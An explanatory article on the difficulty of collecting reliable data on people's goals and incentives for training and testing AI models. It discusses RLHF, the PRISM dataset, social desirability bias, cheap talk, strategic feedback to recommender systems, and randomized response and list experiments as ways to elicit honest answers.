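# The difficulty of collecting data on people's goals and incentives for training and testing AI models

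## What does a dataset of human goals and incentives record?

Data on human goals and incentives are records of what people are trying to achieve and of the rewards, penalties and pressures that affect them as they do so. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) collect these records as survey answers, ratings of a model's replies, explanations of decisions, or logs of people's choices. They use them to train models to act on what people want, and to test whether a model can infer a person's goals. Researchers can't observe a goal, so they have to infer it from what a person says and does, and a wrong inference can go unnoticed in a dataset for years.

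### An adviser, a commission and a question

Suppose a financial adviser can offer a client two funds. Fund A pays the adviser a 5% commission on the sum invested, and fund B pays 1%. The adviser recommends fund A. A researcher asks why, and the adviser answers that fund A suited the client better.

A *goal* is an outcome that a person is trying to bring about. An *incentive* is a reward, penalty or pressure in the person's situation that favours one action over another, whether or not the person adopts it as a goal. The commission is an incentive. It is documented in the adviser's contract, and it exists even if the adviser never thinks about it. Serving the client is the stated goal, which the researcher has in writing. Neither document shows the actual goal. The adviser may have wanted the commission, may have wanted to serve the client and honestly judged fund A to be better, or may have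 wanted both and never noticed which one decided the recommendation. The contract, the recommendation and the adviser's answer are consistent with all three possibilities.

The contract establishes that the adviser had something to gain from fund A, but not that the adviser recommended it for the money. Another adviser with an identical contract may well recommend fund B.

Economists draw a related distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or would choose; a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers they want from their choices. If the adviser says "I would always pick the cheaper fund for a client like this", that is a stated preference. If the sales file shows fund A in 80 of 100 similar cases, an observer may infer that the adviser prefers fund A. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which uses the distinction to study language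 models, explains that the two differ because statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while people make choices under constraints and trade-offs.

Even so, the revealed preference is not necessarily what the adviser really wants, because a record of eighty sales of fund A does not show why the adviser made them. Iason Gabriel also notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually encounter. The sales file therefore cannot reliably show how the adviser would treat a fund the firm has never offered.

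*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that AI researchers sometimes use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably when they describe what a model should follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes preferences as depending on a person's current understanding of the options. An adviser who learns that fund B has lower fees may switch to it while still pursuing the same goal. A dataset that recorded the old preference as a goal would then be wrong about the adviser.

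### Training on the record and testing against it

The best-known way to train on such data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these judgements, so that it gives higher scores to the replies people preferred, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. In the standard formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

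σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. The reward is therefore never observed. It is a quantity that the developer infers from comparisons, much as the researcher infers the adviser's goal.

Liu and colleagues use an exchange from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, to show that a dataset can record a preference without the reason for it. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second reply, and a developer can use that comparison to train a model. The comparison doesn't record whether the participant liked the correct name, the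 advice or just the fuller answer.

Survey answers can also become training data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned responses to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples representing people in 20 countries. Any error in the original answers can pass into the examples.

Testing also requires a *ground truth*, the record that the tester treats as correct. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an explainer on machine learning, defines it as the label that gives a model the right answer. The label on a photograph of a cat is easy to check, but the closest available record of a person's goal is usually their own statement. If the tester wants to check that statement, using it as the ground truth makes the test circular.

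Take 100 advisers who all say that they acted for the client, and suppose that 30 of them in fact acted for the commission. A model that answers "for the client" every time scores 100% against the statements. A model that identifies every adviser's actual goal scores 70%. The test ranks the worse model first. To avoid this, the tester needs evidence that does not come from the statement under examination. (If the tester only wants to know whether a model can predict what advisers *say*, the statements are a perfectly good ground truth.)

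### PRISM: what people asked for and what they rated highly

PRISM is useful here because it records both survey answers and ratings from the same people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific in November and December 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Two subsamples were meant to match the census in Britain and the United States, but the sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated.

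Participants first completed a survey, using sliders recorded as scores from 0 to 100 to mark how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They also wrote a few sentences describing how an AI should behave. Each participant then had conversations with AI models, usually six: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer between "Terrible" and "Perfect". Afterwards participants scored how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

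Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, give the averages for the 1,396 participants in their analysis:

| Attribute | Importance stated in the survey | Importance as a reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 |
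| Reflecting my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Values were the only attribute that mattered more in participants' reasons than in the survey. The study's design may partly explain this. Most of the conversations were about values or controversies, and participants could mark an attribute as not applicable to a conversation, which they could not do in the survey.

The written answers partly agree with the top of the table. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value was requested in as many as a quarter. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" rather than considered positions.

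People's ratings partly reflected the length of the replies, which the survey had not asked about. Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt and found that length had the strongest association with ratings, with an increase of one standard deviation going with 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt went with 3.69 more points and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers with 2.14 fewer, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Length had this association even though Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to stay within 50 words to keep it from influencing the ratings.

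The survey scores for participants' stated priorities also did not help to predict their choices. A baseline that ignored these scores put 65.8% of reply pairs in the right order. Chen and colleagues added the scores in four different ways, and accuracy changed by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points.

The participants may still have reported accurately what they wanted. They also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, so they may have used length to judge the quality they had asked for. And participants who gave an attribute high priority did favour models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. The survey scores therefore carry some information, though more about perceived qualities than about measurable features of the text.

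People can misjudge the quality of a reply. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the participant had picked the reply with the most factual errors. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how someone can sincerely say they want the truth and still choose a less accurate reply. Kirk and colleagues call these ratings "contextual preferences". They avoid the term "revealed preference" because economists use it for inferences that depend on assumptions about how people choose.

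PRISM records very little about incentives. The incentive it documents best is the hourly payment, which applies to all participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' incentives in such a task may differ from those of the wider population.

In a follow-up, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the dataset's 2023 ratings and brought back 530 of the participants in 2025 to judge them. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play each participant and rank the same conversations. When shown the participant's own transcripts, GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite among four models 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participant's ranking is a fair ground truth here because GPT-4o's task was to predict it, although participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time.

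### Four questions to put to any record

*The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that labelling data for AI resembles answering a survey, and it borrows an account of how people answer from survey research. A person understands the question, searches memory, combines what comes to mind into an answer, and fits that answer to the available options, and errors can occur at every step. Even if the person and the researcher understand the question in the same way, which they often would not for "truthfulness" in PRISM, there are four more questions to ask about a record of a goal.

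- Did the person know the goal? A search of memory can miss what mattered. If the commission tipped the adviser's choice without the adviser noticing, an entirely honest answer will be false.
- Did the goal exist before the question? Eckman and colleagues point out that people often have no fixed opinion to retrieve and form one on the spot, under the influence of the wording and of earlier questions. An adviser who recommended fund A out of habit may first think of the client's interest as a reason when the researcher asks for one.
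- Did the person report it truthfully? A respondent may know the answer and edit it to avoid disclosing something sensitive. An adviser whose employer could read the reply has an obvious motive to do so.
- Does it still hold? The firm may equalise its commissions next year, or the adviser may come to care about different things.

In PRISM-X, 92% of the returning participants agreed that the description they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. This figure probably overstates how stable their wants were, because they could see the old description when they answered. Eckman and colleagues report that people who see their earlier answer tend to confirm it rather than update it.

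It matters which question a record fails, because a remedy for one failure may not fix another. For example, a promise of anonymity might persuade the adviser to admit to a known motive, but an adviser who is unaware of the motive still couldn't report it.

### Random and systematic error

These failures also differ in whether more data can fix them. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *systematic error* as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. It defines *random error* as the component that varies unpredictably, with an average generally assumed to be zero.

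Suppose a firm asks its advisers how much the commission influenced them, from 0 to 100, and the true average is 40. Some answers are too high and others too low, with a standard deviation of 20, because people misremember or click carelessly. If these errors are independent, they largely cancel out in a large sample. The average of n answers has a standard error of 20/√n, which is 10 points with four answers, 2 points with 100, and 0.2 points with 10,000.

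If every adviser also lowers their answer by 15 points to look better, the average lands around 25, give or take 2 with 100 answers and 0.2 with 10,000. The firm has paid for a hundred times as much data to get a more precise estimate that is still 15 points too low. Asking the same advisers again would produce 25 again, so neither the size of the dataset nor its consistency shows the error.

The same reasoning applies to *annotators*, the people, usually paid, who supply judgements for training and testing. Each may have a slight bias. Eckman and colleagues explain that these biases cancel out when there are many annotators and none dominates the dataset, but their model assumes that the biases centre on zero. That assumption fails for advisers who all earn more from fund A and would all rather not say that this influenced them.

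## Why do people misstate goals they know they have?

An adviser who knows they sold fund A for the commission may still tell a researcher that it suited the client better. By admitting the truth, the adviser could lose a job, a good reputation or some self-respect. Other people misstate their goals to get a better deal, to influence what a system shows them next, or to finish a paid questionnaire faster. These motives can bias answers in different directions, so a developer who wants to correct a record has to know which of them affected it.

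### Punishment, reputation and self-image

*Social desirability bias* is people's tendency to shift their answers towards what they think others approve of. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) traces it to fear of material consequences and concern about how one looks to others and to oneself.

The material consequences can be serious. The adviser could lose the job, a benefit claimant could lose the benefit, and a migrant who admits to unauthorised work could lose the right to stay. Such fears can be reasonable even when researchers promise anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2013 study showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, could reveal who the workers were. They also cite a calculation that postcode, gender and date of birth together can identify 87% of the US population. Researchers often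 publish demographic details alongside people's answers. Material motives can also lead people to claim goals they don't have. For example, someone who hopes for a place on a training scheme has a reason to tell its evaluators that they want to start a business, even if they don't.

People may misreport to protect their reputation even when nobody can punish them. In Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form and checked their answers against the electoral register. On the phone, 4.2% claimed a vote they hadn't cast, compared with 2.8% on the web. In both groups, 0.3% denied a vote they had cast. The live interviewer apparently made people more willing to claim falsely that they had voted, but didn't affect how often they made ordinary mistakes.

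The economist Timur Kuran extended this idea from individuals to groups. In 1987 he coined the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived public pressure. He defined public opinion as the distribution of preferences that people express, and private opinion as the distribution of preferences that they hold. A policy that most people dislike can therefore look popular, and each person who stays quiet adds to the pressure on everyone else.

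Suppose ten advisers all want their firm to abolish commissions. Two of them will say so once one colleague has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and so on. Nobody wants to go first, so a staff survey with names attached finds no support. Then one of the first two loses patience and speaks. The other follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken. Repeating the survey would now show 100% support instead of 0%, though what the advisers want hasn't changed.

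Kuran also described *knowledge falsification*, in which people misrepresent what they know to make a false preference believable. An adviser who falsely says that fund A was best for the client may also have to pretend they hadn't heard about fund B's lower fees. This makes it harder to check a stated goal by asking what the person knew, because the two false answers will agree.

Self-image can affect an answer even when nobody else will see it. An adviser filling in an anonymous form may still not want to tick "I did it for the money". Bursztyn and colleagues describe people protecting a favourable view of themselves by selectively attending to and remembering information. An adviser who does this for long enough may no longer know their own motive, so it is hard to tell this kind of misreporting from honest ignorance.

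### Checking answers against records

To measure how much people misreport, Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compared each person's answer with an independent record, such as a tax file, an electoral register or a blood test.

The *false negative rate* is the share of people who did something but deny it. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who did not do it but say they did. We would not expect errors caused only by carelessness to favour the flattering answer. Social desirability bias would produce many false negatives for behaviour people disapprove of, and many false positives for behaviour they admire.

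A study of tax evasion by firms in Uganda measured misreporting outside the laboratory. Administrative records indicated that 43% of the firms had evaded tax, but only 9% of the 1,571 firms that answered a direct question admitted it. Of the firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it, while 5% of the compliant firms reported evasion they had not committed. Anyone who used these answers as labels would mark 91 of every 100 firms as compliant and be wrong about roughly 37 of them.

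The same pattern appears across the studies for which Bursztyn and colleagues give both rates. Here are seven of them, with the errors sorted by whether they made the respondent look better or worse.

| Behaviour | Answers matching the record | False answers that looked better | False answers that looked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 79% | 90% of cheats | 0% of honest players |
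| Business tax evasion, Uganda | 60% | 85% of evaders | 5% of compliant firms |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 89% | 33% of smokers | 2% of non-smokers |
| Voting, Norway | 96% | 26% of non-voters | 1% of voters |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 96% | 18% of smokers | 1% of non-smokers |
| Completing tertiary education | 91% | 12% of non-completers | 4% of completers |
| Covid vaccination | 96% | 8% of the unvaccinated | 2% of the vaccinated |

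Self-reports were fairly accurate for education, vaccination, voting and applying for unemployment insurance. In the last case, 8% of respondents said they had applied, and about 9% had. In a small study of students, 29% said they had failed a class, and 30% had.

But overall accuracy can be high because most people did what others approve of. In the Norwegian data, which cover elections from 1969 to 2021, only 14% of respondents had not voted. A quarter of these non-voters said that they had, yet 96% of all answers were correct. The records would be much less than 96% reliable for a developer who wanted to know why people don't vote.

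In one study of 219 people with criminal convictions, only 58% admitted to having one. The state already had a record of the convictions, so fear of punishment can't explain all the denials, and embarrassment seems a more likely reason.

All of these studies check behaviour, but goals are usually harder to check. A tax office can establish that a firm underpaid, but it has no comparable record of whether the owner meant to cheat, wanted to keep paying the staff, or misread the rules. Researchers can only run such studies where records exist, and the 85% comes from a subject with heavy penalties, so it does not estimate how often people hide their motives. It is reasonable to expect people to shade their reported goals towards what their audience approves of too, but the size of the error is unknown.

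The study that comes closest to measuring goals asked people what they would do if they received money by mistake. Of 156 people, 65% said they would return it, and 32% did. Even this gap doesn't show that people lied, because some may have meant what they said and found it harder to return the money once it arrived.

### Bargaining and cheap talk

In a negotiation, people may hide a respectable goal because the other side could use it against them. Suppose a job candidate would give up £6,000 of salary a year to work from home two days a week, and this arrangement would cost the employer £1,000 a year. If the employer knows this, the two can easily find a deal that benefits both, but the employer can also demand a £5,000 pay cut in return. A candidate who appears indifferent to working from home might get it for a much smaller cut, or might never get it because the employer doesn't think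 to offer it.

*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) found in two experiments that negotiators got worse results when they revealed their preferences. Experienced negotiators did far better than novices, especially when the stakes were high and one side's gain was the other's loss.

Some negotiators go further and invent a disagreement. Suppose a job candidate and an employer both want a June start. The candidate can pretend to prefer September, then "give way" on the date in exchange for more money. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants misrepresented a shared interest like this in 28% of simulated negotiations. Some stated a false preference, and others kept quiet while the other person offered what they already wanted. The strategy led to favourable outcomes, but it was less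 common when both sides realised that they wanted the same thing. If a developer trained a model on a transcript of the candidate's negotiation, the data would falsely show that the candidate wanted September and gave it up.

Economists call statements like the candidate's *cheap talk* because the speaker can make them without direct penalty, they bind nobody, and no third party can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can still carry information, and that the amount depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

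The adviser and the client can illustrate a standard version of their model. Let t, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the client's savings that would best go into fund A. The adviser knows t, while the client knows only that all values are equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the client then invests a share a. Their payoffs are

client: −(a − t)², adviser: −(a − t − b)².

The client does best when a = t and the adviser does best when a = t + b, so b measures their conflict of interest.

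If b is 0.05 and the client believed any figure the adviser gave, an adviser who knew that t was 0.30 would say 0.35. A client who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the adviser a reason to add more, and the client could no longer work out t exactly from the figure. Crawford and Sobel looked for *equilibria*, in which neither side can do better by changing how they talk or listen. They proved that in an equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several ranges t falls into.

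With two ranges, the cut-off c is easy to calculate. A client who hears "low" invests the middle of the lower range, c/2, and a client who hears "high" invests (1 + c)/2. An adviser whose t is exactly at the cut-off must be equally happy with either message, so the adviser's ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between the two investments:

c + b = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.4, and the client invests either 0.2 or 0.7. An adviser with t = 0.35 wants the client to invest 0.40, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so the adviser truthfully says "low" despite the commission. The cut-off falls as b grows. It reaches zero at b = 0.25, where the adviser can't credibly tell the client anything.

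When the conflict of interest is small, the adviser can communicate more precisely. With b = 0.05 there is also an equilibrium with three ranges, which meet at about 0.13 and 0.47. The top range is the widest, so the adviser is vaguest when recommending the most of fund A. There is always another equilibrium, in which the client ignores everything the adviser says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

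People reveal more of what they know than game theory predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), one participant saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to another, who then chose an action. The receiver earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed amount (0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the treatment). In the most informative equilibrium, the correlation between number and action should fall from 1 to 0.87, 0.71 and 0 as that amount increases.

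The correlation fell as interests diverged, but it stayed clearly positive even with a difference of 4. When senders in that treatment reported a 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and higher in 11%, with an average of 3.25. Most of these messages were exaggerated, but a receiver who knew which way senders exaggerated could still learn something from them. Cai and Wang identified some senders who always told the truth, and saw no sign over 31 rounds that participants were learning to play as the theory predicts.

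*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes this excess of information as a persistent finding in such experiments. It does not necessarily reflect a preference for honesty, because the vast majority of truthful messages in the paper's strategic task were also the sender's best move, given what the sender believed about the other player.

A biased statement can therefore still be useful to someone who knows the direction and approximate size of the bias. Cai and Wang knew both because they had set the payoffs. A researcher who has the adviser's contract knows that fund A pays four percentage points more, but doesn't know how much the adviser cares about the money, which affects b.

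### Answering to steer a system

People can also adjust their behaviour to influence a system that learns from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. Only the instructions varied, and the player chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did affected the next song.

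The *incentive condition* varied what participants stood to gain. Cen and colleagues told half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes.

The *information condition* varied what participants learned about the algorithm before the second session. Some learned that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest received no such information and continued as they would on Spotify.

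Both conditions changed what people did. Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Cen and colleagues' abstract reports a 1.9-fold difference, although the ratio of these averages is about 1.8. The uninformed group's average was in between. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song.

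People who hear that an algorithm is tracking their likes may press the button because they think the researchers want them to, a problem known as *experimenter demand*. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, each participant saw only one incentive condition, which did not mention how the algorithm worked but still affected every outcome. Second, participants changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, the listening-time group gave fewer likes. Third, younger and older participants responded differently, which a shared wish to please the researchers would not easily explain.

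These replies are not equally strong. Someone who has just heard that listening time matters may press fewer buttons because they are distracted. The evidence on age is also thin, since the only statistically significant difference reported between the age groups was in fast skips. Another problem is that information about the algorithm had much the same effect on people who expected no recommendations and so had nothing to gain from steering it. Habits from real platforms could explain this, as Cen and colleagues suggest, but so could experimenter demand. The incentive condition is better evidence, because it changed people's behaviour without their being told which buttons mattered.

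However, participants who expect recommendations may click more because they are honestly rating more songs. The clearest evidence of misleading feedback comes from the survey after the experiment. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another didn't give a thumbs-up to songs they enjoyed, to keep similar artists out of their feed. Others kept several accounts or used private browsing.

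In the same survey, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. When asked whether they ever "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it in daily life, about 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These last figures are rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some.

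The Blink-182 fan's thumbs-up is false if the developer takes it as a judgement of the song, but accurate if the developer takes it as a request for more punk. People who know that their ratings will train a chatbot can also use them to influence its future replies. Someone who wants franker answers could rate a good but slightly cautious reply as terrible, and the dataset would then contain a low score for a reply that the person thought was good.

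### Answering to finish sooner

Many paid contributors will never use the model they help to train, and may care more about finishing than about answering accurately. If a survey pays £3, a contributor who takes 20 minutes earns £9 an hour, and one who takes 10 minutes earns £18 an hour.

Survey respondents sometimes give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, which researchers call *motivated misreporting*. Suppose a questionnaire asks advisers whether they considered the commission, compared fees, and discussed retirement plans, and each "yes" leads to four more questions. After the first "yes", an adviser knows that "no" is quicker. Researchers can detect this by asking some respondents all the opening questions before any follow-ups. These respondents don't yet know that "yes" leads to more questions, and they tend to say it more often than respondents who get the follow-ups after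 each "yes".

This motive can work with social desirability or against it. Both encourage the adviser to deny having considered the commission. But an adviser in a hurry will also deny having discussed retirement plans, even though having done so would reflect well on them. Similarly, if an annotation tool makes annotators write a justification every time they mark a reply as harmful, they have a reason to mark it as harmless.

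A contributor can save time by having a chatbot write the answer. Questions about goals are especially vulnerable because they often ask for a few sentences of free text and have no correct answer to check against. The chatbot may produce a plausible goal that the contributor never had. If many contributors use similar models, their answers may be wrong in similar ways, and the developer would be training on chatbot output instead of people's own accounts of their goals.

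Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, say that contributors are turning to language models to speed up their tasks, and cite two studies from 2023. Those studies are evidence that the practice exists, but they are too old to tell us how common it is in late 2026, when models are far better and more than a billion people use AI. The rate probably also varies by task, because a chatbot saves more time on a written explanation than on a choice between two buttons.

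Santy and colleagues point out that careless use of AI can go unnoticed because work of this kind often has no clear standard of quality. But a contributor who writes an honest answer and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar has still reported their own goal, even if the final text looks machine-written.

Even a good detector would make serious mistakes. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, a detector with a 20% false negative rate and a 5% false positive rate would catch 80 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 human answers, so more than a third of the flagged answers would be written by people. If people whose writing resembles a chatbot's also have different goals from others, deleting their answers would distort the dataset in a new way.

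### Does payment itself damage the data?

Santy and colleagues argue that data platforms erode contributors' *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake, by relying on pay and splitting work into tiny tasks. Detecting shortcuts, they argue, doesn't address this deeper problem. Contributors come to care only about finishing, the platform responds with more pay and tighter control, and contributors' interest falls further. They recommend using payment sparingly and building settings, such as games, in which people contribute because they enjoy it.

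Santy and colleagues' main experimental support is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward, and received it, later spent less time drawing by choice than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. The drawings by children who had been promised a reward were also rated slightly lower. Santy and colleagues also cite Wikipedia, whose unpaid contributors produce some of the best human data available.

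The experiment on children's drawing is a poor match for paid surveys. The children enjoyed drawing before anyone rewarded them, and they lost interest after the rewards stopped. Few people fill in questionnaires about their goals for fun, so payment may have little enjoyment to destroy, and it continues for as long as the work does. Wikipedia differs from a survey platform in much more than pay. Its contributors choose their subjects, and other people can correct what they write, which nobody can do with a stranger's account of their own goals.

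However, Santy and colleagues also cite several studies supporting the common view that higher pay brings more effort and better work. Their paper is an argument about how to design data collection and contains no new experiment. A direct test would ask similar people the same questions under different payment schemes and include some questions whose answers the researchers could verify.

Removing payment would not remove incentives. Nobody pays Spotify users to press "like", but many of Cen and colleagues' participants described using such buttons strategically. Santy and colleagues describe users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, who objected so strongly to AI companies profiting from their posts that they altered or deleted them, which spoiled the data.

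Santy and colleagues' criticism of *how* platforms pay is more convincing. A fixed price per task rewards speed whatever a contributor's other motives are, and they cite research that favours paying for a quota of work instead. That might reduce skipped questions and answers written by chatbots, but it would not address an adviser's fear of losing a job.

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards attract different people, so data collected through a game may over-represent people who enjoy it. The game also gives its players a goal, so a record of someone trying hard to win at Minecraft is good evidence of what they wanted during the game, but little evidence of what they want from an employer, a financial adviser or an AI model.

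## Can privacy protection or payment produce honest answers?

An adviser who is afraid of the employer might tell the truth if nobody could work out what they had answered, and one who is in a hurry might do so for money. Researchers have built techniques on both ideas. Some work perfectly in theory, but their results with real people are much less consistent.

The simplest protection is a promise of anonymity, which respondents have to take on trust. Bursztyn and colleagues compare such promises to cheap talk, and warn that stressing anonymity too heavily may make a question seem more dangerous. Randomized response and list experiments offer stronger protection, because respondents can see for themselves why their answers reveal little.

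### Hiding one answer among many

Stanley Warner introduced *randomized response* in 1965. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 advisers whether they have ever recommended a fund because it paid them more. Each adviser first spins a wheel in private. The wheel has a one-half chance of landing on "answer truthfully", a one-quarter chance of landing on "say yes", and a one-quarter chance of landing on "say no". The firm never sees the result, so it can't tell whether an adviser who says "yes" has recommended a fund for that reason or just landed on "say yes".

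If p is the true share of advisers who have done this, the share who say "yes" is

p/2 + 1/4.

When 40% say "yes", p = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30, so the firm learns that about 30% of its advisers have done it.

The answers reveal very little about any one adviser. Of the 300 advisers who have done it, 225 say "yes": 150 because they are answering truthfully and 75 because their spin of the wheel required it. Of the other 700, 175 say "yes" because of their spin. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that an adviser has done it from 30% to only 56%. A developer who used the answers as labels would get 250 of the 1,000 wrong, compared with 300 if they labelled everyone "no" without asking.

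The developer can't learn more from each answer without giving up the protection, because the employer would learn more too. The data can still show whether a behaviour is more common in one group than another, for example among advisers with larger commissions. But even if everyone follows the instructions, the survey needs about 4.6 times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

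A *list experiment* hides each person's answer in a total. The firm randomly splits its advisers into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than five years", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those three statements and a fourth, "I have recommended a fund because it paid me more." If the average counts are 1.4 and 1.7, the difference implies that the fourth statement is true of 30% of advisers. Again, the firm gets a rate for the group but can't label individual advisers.

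An adviser for whom all four statements are true has to answer "four", which reveals the secret, so researchers pick harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The estimate is also noisy. If the totals have a standard deviation of 0.9, its standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 were asked directly and answered honestly.

### Do these methods get closer to the truth?

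Randomized response and list experiments usually give higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a review in which randomized response raised estimates by 11 percentage points on average. Higher estimates can come from confused respondents as well as honest ones, though many researchers have taken them as a sign of honesty. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by comparing answers with individual records.

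The Ugandan tax study made that comparison. According to the records, 43% of the firms had evaded tax. Researchers can estimate the rate separately for firms that evaded and firms that complied, which lets them calculate the errors without decoding any single firm's answer.

| Method | Estimated share of evaders | Evaders missed | Compliant firms counted as evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% |
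| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% |
| Randomized response | 30% | 65% | 27% |

Randomized response was less accurate overall than the direct question (57% versus 60%), although it looks best on the estimates alone. Compliant firms make up about half of its 30% estimate. It identified more of the real evaders than the direct question did, but it wrongly added an even larger number of compliant firms.

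Errors like these can cancel out, making a list experiment look more accurate than it is. One on voting in the 2017 British election estimated the share of non-voters at 14%, close to the true 13%, while direct questions gave 10%. Yet the list method missed 43% of the non-voters, compared with 27% for direct questions, and wrongly counted 8% of the voters as non-voters. The researchers found signs that people had given a plausible number without working through the list. These two projects, on Ugandan firms and on British and New Zealand voters, are the only ones Bursztyn and colleagues know of that check list experiments against individual records.

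Researchers have checked randomized response more often, with very uneven results. Among people known to have committed social security fraud, 25% admitted it in a face-to-face interview, compared with 43% and 49% under two versions of randomized response. In a small study of people who had gone bankrupt, randomized response raised the admission rate from 71% to the correct 100%. Among people with criminal convictions, it made almost no difference (60% instead of 58%). In an experiment where more than half of the participants had cheated when marking their own test, randomized response put the share of cheaters at 3%, compared with 27% for a direct question.

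Another experiment gave an estimate of −26%. Impossible results like this arise when people refuse to say "yes" on instruction. The firm would get −26% with the wheel above if only 12% of advisers said "yes", although the wheel alone should produce 25%. An innocent adviser may hate appearing to confess, even when everyone knows the rules. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of participants said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

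Neither method addresses respondents' wish to think well of themselves, since an adviser has to admit a motive privately before counting it in a list. Bursztyn and coauthors suggest other approaches to this problem, such as forgiving wording or questions about what colleagues do, but evidence is mixed for the first and limited for the second.

### Paying for a true price

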